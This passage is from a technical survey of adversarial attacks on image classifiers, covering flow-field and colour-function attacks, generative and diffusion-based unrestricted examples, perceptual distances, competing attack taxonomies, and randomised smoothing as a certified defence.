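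*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces the three parameters with six, to cover scaling and cropping as well. It requires ‖w‖ ≤ ε, where w lists how far each parameter is from the value that leaves the image unchanged. The allowed set is again a norm ball, but it contains transformations instead of pixel changes.

### Moving pixels by different amounts

Xiao and colleagues give every pixel its own displacement. Their attack, stAdv, builds the new image by looking up each value at a slightly different place in the old one:

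x'(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

The list of displacements is called a flow field. A displacement usually points to a position between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixel values. If a pixel has the value 0.8, its right-hand neighbour has 0.4 and the displacement is a quarter of a pixel to the right, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 of these displacements, each with a horizontal and a vertical part, which is far too many for a grid search. The attack uses gradients to minimise

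attack loss + τ × roughness, with τ = 0.05

where the roughness adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. It produced the chosen wrong label at least 99.95 per cent of the time on three MNIST networks, and 99.6 and 98.8 per cent of the time on two CIFAR-10 networks.

A flow field can only rearrange and average existing pixel values, so unlike noise, it can't change an evenly grey picture. Displacements therefore change the image most where neighbouring pixels differ, and Xiao and colleagues found that the largest displacements were usually near the edges of objects. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90 per cent of the displacement was on the bike.

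The roughness term is zero when every pixel moves by the same amount, because neighbouring displacements don't differ, so the attack could shift the whole picture any distance without a penalty. *Joint Adversarial Training* makes the related criticism that stAdv sets no direct limit on the deformation, and proposes an explicit budget. A penalty discourages the attacker from using some images but doesn't define which ones are allowed, and without a definite set of allowed images nobody can state what a model is robust to.

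Geometric changes can also be as local as a patch. *SSTA* (2023), for example, applies a flow field only inside a mask over the image's most salient region.

### One colour rule for every pixel

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, choose a single function f that turns each colour into another, and apply it to the whole image:

(x₁, x₂, … ) becomes (f(x₁), f(x₂), … )

where each xᵢ is the colour of one pixel. Pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour, so a plain blue sky stays plain. Laidlaw and Feizi call ordinary noise "additive" because the attacker chooses a separate change for each value. Used in that sense, the word does mark a real difference.

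Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, assigns a new colour to each point on a 25 × 25 × 25 grid of colours and interpolates between them. Each channel can change by up to 0.1, which is about 25 steps out of 255 and three times the usual limit for noise on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people notice uniform changes less. With a smoothness penalty, similar colours also tend to change in similar ways, so if greens become lighter, yellow-greens do too.

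On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.2 to 5.9 per cent. A version that used CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances between colours look roughly equal to people, reduced it to 3.0 per cent, and noise with a budget of 8/255 reduced it to zero. Converting images to greyscale before classification gave little protection, as the accuracy of a network trained on greyscale images still fell from 88.3 to 4.1 per cent. The colour rule can lighten some colours and darken others, and these differences remain after the conversion.

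Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining noise with a colour rule can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels are both at 0.5, noise can change each by up to 0.03, and the colour rule can multiply all values by a single number from 0.8 to 1.2. The attacker darkens both pixels to 0.4, then raises the first to 0.43. Noise alone can't do this, because the second pixel has moved by 0.1. The colour rule alone can't either, because it keeps equal pixels equal. Testing a model separately against noise and against recolouring therefore leaves some of the images that the combination can produce untested.

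The rule also does not depend on position in the image. A rule that changes only reds alters most of a sunset, but only the stop sign in a street scene where nothing else is red.

### Editing named attributes

Some papers use "semantic" for any recolouring. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), for example, is about shifting hue and saturation. Others reserve the word for edits to particular attributes, such as hair colour or glasses. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) makes such edits with a generative model, a network that produces images. The goal was to make a face-verification system accept one person's photograph as a match for another's.

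The generator takes a photograph x and a list of attributes c, and redraws the face with new attributes c_new, for instance with blond hair. The attacker then looks for an image between the two versions. The simplest way is to blend the attribute lists with one number α:

c* = αc + (1 − α)c_new

The alternative is to blend the generator's internal features. If E is the half of the generator that turns a picture into features and D is the half that turns features back into a picture, the altered image is

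x' = D( β ⊙ E(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ E(x, c_new) )

where β has a separate number between 0 and 1 for every feature. A smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring entries of β similar.

Against one network, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a thousand, blending attributes succeeded on only one of 1,280 faces (0.08 per cent). Blending features succeeded on all of them with the best choices of layer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the features give the attacker more freedom.

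That explanation is probably right, but it weakens the idea that the change in hair colour fools the system. Changing hair colour alone almost never did, and the attack worked once it could adjust thousands of other numbers. When the researchers applied the same method to street scenes of 256 by 256 pixels, the feature map had 262,144 entries, more than the 196,608 values in the picture. Much of the attack's strength may therefore come from a pattern that has little to do with the attribute it appears to edit.

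At a stricter threshold, edits such as pale skin worked better than those such as a slightly open mouth. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. Another possible explanation is that changing skin tone affects more of the picture, which may give the attacker more room to alter the image.

### Images with no original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original photograph altogether. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can recognise and for which

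f(x) ≠ o(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's label and o(x) is the label people would give. An image made from scratch has no original to subtract, so there is no d. The formula x + d covers every altered image, but these images aren't alterations, and strictly speaking they aren't perturbations either. An ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong meets the definition too, as in the attack by repeated submission that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

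Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Their version also accepts a requested label. The attack works as follows:

1. Request a digit, say a 3, and draw a random list of numbers z⁰, the latent code from which the generator draws one particular 3.
2. Adjust the code with gradients until the classifier under attack gives the image a wrong label.
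3. During the search, penalise codes far from z⁰ and images that a separate classifier, trained with the GAN, doesn't recognise as a 3.

Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit to attack each of two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. Every image fooled its classifier by design, so the success rate is the share that people recognised as the requested digit. It was 86.6 per cent for one classifier and 88.8 per cent for the other. As the researchers acknowledge, the proofs behind the defences still hold, because they cover only changes of at most 0.1 to an existing image.

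More recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise and can turn pure noise into a realistic image in many small steps. After each denoising step, *ScoreAdv* (2025) changes the picture slightly along the gradient for the target label, then blends it with an equally noisy version of a reference image. The DA attack, described in *SCOOTER* (2025), instead adjusts the latent code and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the layout of the scene.

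*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) finds that keeping an image visually consistent conflicts with fooling the classifier, and handles the two goals in separate stages. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) moves further from the original photograph and uses a written instruction to define what the image must show. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) applies diffusion to black-box attacks.

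These constraint sets are much harder to check than a norm ball. A computer can immediately check whether every pixel value lies within 8/255 of the original, but it has no comparable test for whether a picture still matches "a red car in the snow".

### When the correct label may have changed

"Semantic" can mean that the attacker edits a meaningful property of the image, or that the meaning of the image changes. A change in meaning undermines the attacker's claim to have fooled the classifier. If a generator turns a 3 into something people read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is right.

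Whether an edit changes the correct answer depends on the task. Making a person's hair blond doesn't change the correct answer for a model that identifies people, but it does for one that classifies hair colour. Qiu and colleagues inserted a car into a street scene, and the model stopped labelling a nearby pedestrian. The car changes the meaning of the scene, but the pedestrian is still there, so the model is wrong about those pixels.

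Images inside a small norm ball mostly keep the original's label, but images in other constraint sets may not. In stAdv, each new pixel can copy its value from anywhere in the original image, so without the roughness penalty an attacker could redraw a handwritten 1 as a 7 using the 1's own black and white pixels.

Studies usually check these changes with human raters, but many don't ask the raters about the label. Xiao and colleagues showed people a photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one in 47.0 per cent of 2,740 trials, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a test by Qiu and colleagues, people picked the adversarial face as the reasonable-looking one 39.1 per cent of the time. A face can look realistic but resemble somebody else, which is the case that matters for face verification.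 Qiu and colleagues limited their edits to 17 attributes that they considered identity-preserving, but the realism test doesn't check that assumption.

Song and colleagues had five people choose a digit for each image, or "N/A" if it didn't look like any digit, and took the majority answer as the label. On ordinary MNIST images, the majority matched the official label 99.6 per cent of the time, so the method is reliable for clear digits.

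It was also necessary because, for images that were supposed to show a 1, the majority agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time for one classifier and 57.3 per cent for the other. Searching for errors makes bad images more common among the images found. Suppose that one generated image in 100 doesn't show the requested digit, and that the classifier misreads one in 100 of the good images but labels the bad ones correctly. Of 10,000 images, the classifier will disagree with the requested label on 100 bad images and 99 good ones, so about half of the apparent errors are the generator's.

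A vote removes most of these cases, though a 3–2 vote counts as much as a unanimous one. Voting also requires a question that ordinary people can answer. Song and colleagues chose to classify digits, and faces as male or female, because these categories were less ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. Five untrained raters would be much less reliable on ImageNet's many dog breeds. A generated face has no real person behind it whose details could settle a disagreement, so the vote is the only standard for labelling it.

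Raters can separately judge whether a generated picture looks real. Most of the digits generated by Song and colleagues were readable, but when they were paired with real ones, people picked out the fakes 76.8 and 78.2 per cent of the time for the two classifiers. Noise strong enough to fool the same classifiers about as often was easier to spot, at 92.9 and 87.6 per cent. *SCOOTER* set out to collect such judgements for diffusion attacks, starting from what it calls a naive hypothesis that they would do better than colour attacks.

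### One distance for all these changes

A distance that matched human perception could put noise, small shifts and recolouring in the same constraint set. An early candidate is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004. It compares small windows at the same position in two images:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ measures how much the two windows vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Making a window slightly brighter leaves the variances and σₓᵧ unchanged, so the score falls only a little. But SSIM compares fixed positions, so if one-pixel stripes shift by one pixel, every light stripe lines up with a dark one and the score falls to nearly −1, the lowest possible.

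Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), from 2018, compares what happens inside a neural network instead. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the outputs of its internal layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the outputs so that their combined L2 length is 1.
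3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the lists for the two images.

The constraint set is then

all x' with ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

which is one more norm ball, this time measured in the network's features. Projecting onto it is difficult, so one of their attacks adds a penalty that starts only when the distance exceeds ε. With this attack, they reduced even the most robust classifier they tested on ImageNet-100 to 2.4 per cent accuracy.

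Laidlaw and colleagues say the perceptual set nearly contains L2 noise, L-infinity noise and small spatial changes. Their diagram of overlapping attacks supports this only indirectly. It shows that nearly all the photographs vulnerable to L2 noise or stAdv were also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, but two attacks can fool a network on the same photograph by changing it in unrelated ways. The set also leaves out visible patches, as they point out, and a 30-degree tilt would be too noticeable to qualify, so it is at best a single constraint set for changes that people don't notice.

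LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks, so there may be changes that people see easily but that hardly affect φ. In one version of the method, the classifier under attack supplies the features used to measure the distance, but Laidlaw and colleagues used a separate network, AlexNet, for their evaluations.

The study also compared LPIPS distance with human perception. Participants saw two images for a second each, with a short blank between them, and said whether the images were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two of the attacks were designed to exploit the LPIPS constraint. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often participants noticed the attack (r = 0.94).

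This answers the objection only in part. The correlation compares averages over groups of images, so it gives little evidence about any one image. A distance based on a network's features had failed the stricter test by Sen and colleagues, which compared changes to the same photograph. The two perceptual attacks were also designed to produce wrong labels, so they would reveal a blind spot in LPIPS only if it helped produce a wrong label. A more direct test would keep the LPIPS distance fixed, search for the most visible change at that distance and show the result to people. In 2008, Wang and Simoncelli proposed a method of this kind for comparing measures of image quality.

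## How published taxonomies classify these attacks, and their hard cases

Most researchers state the division between faint noise and patches in a sentence or two of background, and few argue for it. Some divide attacks by the region that changes, others by whether a person can see the change. Both criteria separate Brown's toaster sticker from noise of 8/255, but they classify many of the attacks in between differently.

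### Region or visibility

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, call an attack global if it changes every pixel and local if it changes only some. This makes the fast gradient sign method global, and JSMA, the one-pixel attack and all patches local. Nakagawa and colleagues also distinguish "global perturbation" from changes to a localised region. They study patches because an attacker using whole-image noise would have to alter everything in the camera's view, which they consider unrealistic.

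In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) classify attacks by visibility. They call noise "the imperceptible adversarial attack" and patches "the perceptible adversarial attack", and they count the one-pixel attack as imperceptible, whereas Qian's group puts it with patches. Both choices are defensible, since a one-pixel change is local and a viewer may well miss it.

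Neither wording fits every attack in its own paper. Qian and colleagues describe Carlini and Wagner's attacks as global, but mention that one of them limits the L0 norm, which means it changes as few pixels as it can. Chen and colleagues look for the smallest patch that produces the target label. Their method fills a rectangle with the matching part of a photograph of the target class, so it only has to choose the four whole-number coordinates of two opposite corners. It then reduces the rectangle's area so that people won't notice the patch. If it worked perfectly, people would not notice an attack that the paper classifies as perceptible.

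Two papers use the word "global" in different senses, neither of which means faint noise. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a paper about a defence, includes tests against a "localized patch attack" and a "global color attack", and treats both as departures from ordinary L-infinity noise. The colour attack adjusts a tone curve for each channel, so it changes the whole image without adding noise. Shirian and colleagues use "global" L1 budget to mean a limit on the total change, which an attacker could concentrate in just 20 values.

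### Schemes with no place for spatial extent

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit, and distinguish five situations:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it in any way, provided it still shows the same thing, such as the same person.
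- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks to a person like a real input.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything with the required kind of content, such as a picture of some cat or an advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything.

The attacker starts from a given image only in the first two categories. A spammer who hides an advertisement in a picture usually composes the picture from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition is unconstrained, because nobody else is looking.

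Some of these situations are subsets of others. A change that nobody can detect also preserves the content, and a recognisable picture of one particular cat is also a picture of a cat. Non-suspicious inputs don't fit into this order. A boxing match shown with a thick border around it may look odd even though its content is preserved. An ordinary photograph of somebody else looks normal but doesn't preserve the original content.

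None of the five categories depends on which pixels change. A patch, a tilt and a recolouring are all content-preserving if the person in the photograph stays recognisable. Gilmer and colleagues call the limits imposed by an attacker's physical tools "somewhat orthogonal" to their scheme.

An attack's class can also change while the image stays the same. In one published example, a group of people banned from a building tries to get one member past its face-recognition cameras. The disguise has to be non-suspicious if guards are watching for odd behaviour, but the attack is unconstrained if there are no guards, even though the disguise and the camera's picture of it may be identical in both cases.

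In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion attacks on images by the attacker's knowledge, and they too leave out spatial extent. Under white-box attacks, they have headings for optimisation methods, universal attacks and physically realisable attacks. Under black-box attacks, they distinguish attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its final label.

The taxonomy doesn't use the word "patch" in its account of evasion, and it describes stickers on road signs as physically realisable attacks. It uses "patch" for a trigger in backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and relabels them, so that the trained model gives the attacker's label to any image with the pattern. Brown's sticker needs no access to the training data, so a reader who looks up "patch" in the taxonomy will find a different attack.

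Other terms also vary in meaning. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack on video "sparse" if it changes a few frames and "dense" if it changes all of them, so changing one pixel in every frame counts as dense, while covering a single frame with noise counts as sparse. They also class universal perturbations as a "functional attack", whereas Laidlaw and Feizi use "functional" for a colour rule applied to every pixel.

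The headings "universal" and "physically realisable" overlap, since a printed patch that works on many photographs fits both. Both headings also sit under white-box attacks, although Brown and colleagues tested their patch on a classifier they hadn't used to make it. This imprecision is tolerable in a report that also covers poisoning, privacy and language models and wasn't meant to sort image attacks finely. NIST plans to update the report by Vassilev and colleagues, but the OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed the March 2025 edition in May 2026.

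Some evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers care little about how much of an image they change. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

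A region-based scheme would separate these methods, since masking covers one area, blurring affects the whole picture and cropping is geometric. Gilmer's scheme would group them as content-constrained, because the page must still look like the login page it imitates. That grouping is probably more useful to someone defending against phishing. The sample is biased, though, because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so any attack that made the detector confidently wrong would be missing.

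### Extent as a limit on the attacker

Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, don't divide attacks into classes. They list the choices that define an attack, with self-driving cars as their main application. Three of these bear on the split between noise and patches:

- **Input constraints:** the attacker may be able to edit the digital image, may have to place an object in front of the camera, or may be able to affect only limited areas of the image. They call the last a spatial constraint.
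- **Scope:** the perturbation may have to work on one image, in a particular context such as snowy roads, or on a large share of all images.
- **Imperceptibility:** the attacker may want a small Lp norm, a small change by some other measure of similarity, an output that looks plausible, or an input that gets past a detector.

An attack can fit several categories in the same list. Patches have a spatial constraint and faint noise has Lp imperceptibility, but an attack may have both properties or neither.

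In simplified form, Assion and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

minimise (average loss over the images in scope) + γ‖δ‖ₚ, with δ in A

The loss is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A is the set of perturbations the attacker can make, so the spatial constraint is part of its definition. The norm is a penalty with weight γ, because the attacker wants to stay unnoticed.

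Many papers instead require ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and Assion and colleagues note that with a suitable γ the two versions have similar or even identical solutions. Whether keeping the change faint is the attacker's goal or a limit on the attacker therefore depends partly on how the problem is written. The choice still matters for defenders, who need a fixed limit to state which changes a model is robust to.

The scheme has no category that fits L0 attacks well. The spatial constraint is a poor fit because the attacker may change any k pixels, not just those in one area. The remaining option, Lp imperceptibility with p = 0, is also a poor fit because the few changed pixels can be bright and easy to see.

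The other gap concerns geometric attacks, because Assion and colleagues' scheme has no separate entry for how an attacker can change the image. It treats rotations and flow fields as examples of imperceptibility. To show that their building blocks are interchangeable, Assion and colleagues took an attack that hides pedestrians from a model that labels street scenes, and replaced its L-infinity norm with the roughness of a flow field. But they also had to replace x + δ, where δ holds three colour changes for each pixel, with T(δ)(x), where δ holds two displacements for each pixel. The swap therefore changed what the attacker could do to the image as well as how to measure whether anyone would notice.

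Their examples, each made from a single image, show that such exchanges are possible but provide little evidence of how well the resulting attacks work.

### Extent as a kind of perturbation

Xu, Lu and Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, reviewed six earlier surveys and found no common standard for classifying attacks. They classify each attack by its target, the attacker's knowledge, and the structure and bounds of the perturbation. The structure can be noise, a spatial transformation, a patch or a semantic change. The bound can be a norm or a perceptual measure such as SSIM or LPIPS, and they use the term "unrestricted" when there is no explicit bound.

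Separating structure from bounds improves on the two-way split, because a semantic change can be slight or drastic. But spatial extent appears on both axes, since a patch is a structure and a limit on the number of changed pixels is a norm bound. Xu and colleagues list JSMA and SparseFool, which change only a few pixels, as noise-based. Every patch is also a sparse perturbation, so it fits both descriptions.

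Some of their definitions also add conditions that the class doesn't require. They describe patches as "visually inconspicuous", but Brown's toaster sticker is conspicuous. They write that spatial transformations work without significant changes to pixel values, but even a one-pixel shift can change nearly every value. They define semantic attacks as changing an image's meaning while keeping it perceptually similar, but changing the meaning might also change the correct label.

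Xu and colleagues use "unrestricted" both for images from generative models and for objects placed in front of a camera. The term means only that the attacker has no explicit limit on the size of the change. It is misleading for physical attacks, because an attacker who can only alter the scene is more restricted in most ways than one who can edit the image file.

The four schemes compare as follows.

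| Scheme | Main basis | Spatial extent | Visibility | Reuse on many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | What the attacker may submit | Not used | Separates some of the situations | Not used |
| Assion and colleagues | The attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and method | A limit on the attacker | A goal | A goal |
| Xu and colleagues | Target, knowledge, structure and bounds | Structure for patches, bounds for pixel counts | Mostly part of the bounds | Not used |
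| Vassilev and colleagues | Knowledge, universality and physical means | Used for video frames only | Mentioned but not used for sorting | A heading |

### Five hard cases

The next table applies the schemes to five attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify the eyeglass frames and universal perturbations, Xu and colleagues classify the lens film and universal perturbations, and Gilmer and colleagues discuss the frames. The other entries follow from the published definitions, and some are debatable.

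| Attack | Gilmer's situations | Assion's options | Xu's structure and bounds | NIST heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed eyeglass frames | Non-suspicious, if guards don't compare faces | Physical, spatial constraint, contextual scope | Patch or semantic, unrestricted | Physically realisable |
| Translucent film on the lens | Content-preserving | Physical, contextual or universal scope | Patch, unrestricted | Physically realisable and universal |
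| Border around the image | Content-preserving | Spatial constraint | Patch, unrestricted | None specific |
| Low-visibility patch | Indistinguishable, if nobody can detect it | Spatial constraint, Lp imperceptibility | Patch or noise, norm | Optimisation-based |
| Universal noise | Indistinguishable, if faint enough | Universal scope, Lp imperceptibility | Noise, norm | Universal |

**Eyeglass frames.** Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on eyeglass frames to make a face-recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. In the photograph, the frames are a connected region with a freely chosen pattern, which makes them a patch. But adding glasses to a face is also a standard example of a semantic edit. The two classifications conflict because one describes the change by its pixels and the other by its meaning.

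Testing plain frames of the same shape could show whether "patch" is the better name for this attack. It would be if only the printed pattern fooled the system, whereas the glasses themselves would be responsible if plain frames worked equally often.

Anyone can see the frames, but a guard may not suspect them, so "visible" can mean either noticeable or suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the frames would be an attacker's best choice at a guarded checkpoint, because the guard might compare the wearer with the photograph that the system returns. An impersonator would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the system. Gilmer and colleagues consider the attack non-suspicious if the guard doesn't compare faces.

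**A film on the lens.** Li and colleagues attacked a classifier in 2019 by putting a translucent sticker on the camera lens. Xu and colleagues list this as a patch, apparently because the attacker sticks something on. But a film over the lens can affect the entire picture, and the scene stays visible through it. A simple model blends each value of the image with the colour of the film:

x' = (1 − a) ⊙ x + a ⊙ c

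Here c is the film's colour and a is its opacity, from 0 for clear to 1 for opaque. If every entry of a is 0 or 1, this is the patch formula. With an opacity of 0.25 and a film colour of 0.1, a bright value of 0.8 becomes 0.625 and a dark value of 0.2 becomes 0.175. The same film lowers the bright value by 0.175 but the dark value by only 0.025.

A film with opacity a and colour c changes a pixel of value x by a(c − x), which is at most a when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A film whose opacity is at most 0.25 everywhere stays within an L-infinity budget of 0.25. To guarantee a budget of 8/255, the film would have to be about 97 per cent clear. The film is also too close to the lens to be in focus, so a printed dot appears as a soft blot and the attacker can't choose each pixel separately.

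In this case, classifying by physical means and classifying by spatial extent give different results. The case is also a counterexample to the claim by Nakagawa and colleagues that physical attackers can't realistically change the whole image. Their claim holds for attackers who can alter only the scene, but not for those who can reach the camera. An attacker who can reach the camera could also tape over the lens, which can blind the system but can't make it report a chosen object.

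**A border around the image.** Suppose an attacker replaces the outer four pixels on every side of the 224 by 224 photograph. The border contains 3,520 pixels, or 7 per cent of the image. These pixels form one connected ring, so the border is a patch by the usual definition. But the smallest rectangle that contains it is the entire image, while a square patch with about the same area would be only 59 pixels wide.

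Researchers define a patch as connected, but "local" suggests that it is also compact, and a ring is connected without being compact. The definition also depends on details that hardly matter. A ring with one small gap is still one patch, but a second gap on the opposite side makes it two.

An attacker might instead add the border outside the photograph. The file then measures 232 by 232 pixels, and x' − x is undefined because the two images have different numbers of pixels. If the system shrinks the file back to 224 by 224, the original photograph becomes about 216 pixels wide and almost any pixel may change. The classifier then receives a patch combined with a geometric change.

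Qian and colleagues call their attack a patch because it changes only part of the image, and imperceptible because the changes are small. They map the areas that support the correct label, keep those above a threshold and add weak noise there, making it strongest where the map's values are highest. In their example, a network labels a photograph "black swan" with 75 per cent confidence before the attack and "crampfish", a kind of electric ray, with 70 per cent confidence afterwards.

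An attack confined to one region of an image is hard to classify when its changes are too small to notice. It is a patch if attacks are divided by region, but noise if they are divided by visibility. Assion's scheme avoids this conflict because it can describe the attack as having both a spatial constraint and Lp imperceptibility.

Two details make "patch" a less certain label. Thresholding a map can leave several separate areas, since the method doesn't require them to be connected. The areas that matter to the classifier are also likely to lie on the main object, where people may look first. Limiting noise to a small area therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to see, as Sen and colleagues found with the cat photograph.

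In a **universal perturbation**, the attacker adds the same faint noise to many images. It has the region, visibility, structure and bounds of ordinary noise, and Xu and colleagues classify it that way. Vassilev and colleagues give it a separate heading because it is reused. Treating reuse as a separate property, as Assion and colleagues do, resolves the conflict.

It is less clear what has to stay the same across images. With universal noise, d stays the same, but with a patch or a lens film, the object stays the same and d varies with the picture underneath. Assion and colleagues' phrase "image-agnostic perturbation" fits all three only if "perturbation" can mean either d or the object.

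Reusing a pattern can also help the defender. Gilmer and colleagues ask who moves first, because a defender who has seen an attacker's inputs can train on them. An attacker who sends the same pattern repeatedly gives the defender examples to train on, though the defender would still have to deal with any new pattern the attacker computed later.

### Adding more classes

One way to handle these cases is to add classes for sparse changes, borders, translucent overlays and faint patches. Short class names are easy to remember, and a benchmark can include one test for each. Xu and colleagues partly take this approach by listing four structures instead of two.

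But with their additions, the eyeglass frames still fall between "patch" and "semantic", and the low-visibility patch between "patch" and "noise". Giving each of these two attacks its own class would solve the problem for them, but the next attack that mixes classes would need another class.

Universal attacks are harder to classify because noise, patches and lens films can all be universal, so a "universal" class would overlap with every other class. Researchers could avoid this by splitting each class into universal and single-image versions, but that would double the number of classes. They could instead put every universal attack in the universal class, but then a faint pattern and a large sticker would be in the same class.

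The number of classes grows quickly if each combination of properties gets its own class. Suppose a change can affect the whole image, one connected region or scattered pixels; it can be small or of any size; it can work on one image or many; and the attacker can use a file or a physical object. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 classes, without distinguishing added noise from warping.

### Describing separate properties

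The alternative is to describe each attack by its support, its magnitude, the transformation it applies, whether it is reused and the physical means. The five cases then look like this:

| Attack | Support | Magnitude | Transformation | Reuse | Physical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | One connected region | Any printable colour | Replaces pixels | Photographs of one wearer | Printed object |
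| Lens film | Up to the whole image | Limited by opacity | Blends with pixels | Many scenes | Film on the camera |
| Border inside the image | Connected ring | Any valid value | Replaces pixels | Either | Usually none |
| Low-visibility patch | Selected areas | Small | Adds to pixels | One image | None |
| Universal noise | Whole image | Small | Adds to pixels | Many images | None |

No two rows are the same, and each earlier conflict is now resolved by a separate column or, for the border, by a more exact entry under support. The eyeglass frames no longer have to be classed as either "patch" or "semantic", since the table describes what happens to the pixels. It doesn't record that people see the result as glasses, so a researcher who cares whether the image looks suspicious would have to add one of Gilmer's situations.

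The descriptions are also longer, and they allow too many combinations to test. Assion and colleagues list nine choices with two to five options each, and picking one option for each choice gives 25,920 combinations. That figure is only a rough guide, because many combinations make no sense and an attack can have several options from the same list. Even so, a benchmark could include only a small fraction of the combinations, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter.

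The properties aren't fully independent. A printer limits the available colours, so printing an attack affects the magnitude of its changes. A rotation can alter pixels almost anywhere in a detailed photograph but leaves most of an evenly grey one unchanged, so its support (the set of changed pixels) depends on the picture. For geometric attacks, the angle and distance are more informative than the support.

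Classifying attacks also requires deciding what counts as small or sparse. Duhme and colleagues avoid a cut-off by measuring sparsity and smoothness on continuous scales. This keeps more information, but the result depends on the choice of measure.

Those measurements describe the perturbations an attack produced, whereas a threat model describes what the attacker was allowed to produce. For example, Shirian and colleagues showed that an L1 budget doesn't require the isolated dots that some searches produce, so calling an L1 attack "sparse" because of one search's results would be misleading. The entries under support and magnitude should state the limits in the constraint set, with measurements of the results reported separately.

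The longer description seems worthwhile in a threat model, because the exact limits decide whether an attack counts against a defence. In a title or a conversation, it is usually enough to name the familiar class and add the property that is unusual for it, as Qian and colleagues do when they call their attack a "visually imperceptible adversarial patch".

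## Whether a defence against one class works against another

If the classes mark real differences between attacks, a defence built for one should often fail on the others. This is easiest to check with certified defences, because each has a proof that covers a precisely defined set of altered images.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It records f's label, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. If f gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

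R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.16. If the runner-up label has probability q, the radius is σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which gives the same result when q = 1 − p.

Adding a perturbation d to an image shifts all its noisy copies by d. In the proof, the worst possible f is one whose correct region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to d. For this f, the probability of the correct label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖₂/σ), which stays above one half while ‖d‖₂ is less than R. Because the noise is the same in every direction, only the length of d matters, whether the change is in one pixel or spread over all of them.

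In practice the defender has to estimate p by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.9, enough to cover the single black-to-white pixel of perturbation C, whose L2 length is 1.7. It doesn't cover the faint noise of perturbation A, whose length is 12.2, or all noise within the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, which can reach a length of 6.1. The 50 by 50 patch of perturbation B has a length of 43.3, so certifying it would take a σ of about 11, which is eleven times the full range of a pixel value and would leave nothing of the photograph visible.

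### Covering every position of a patch

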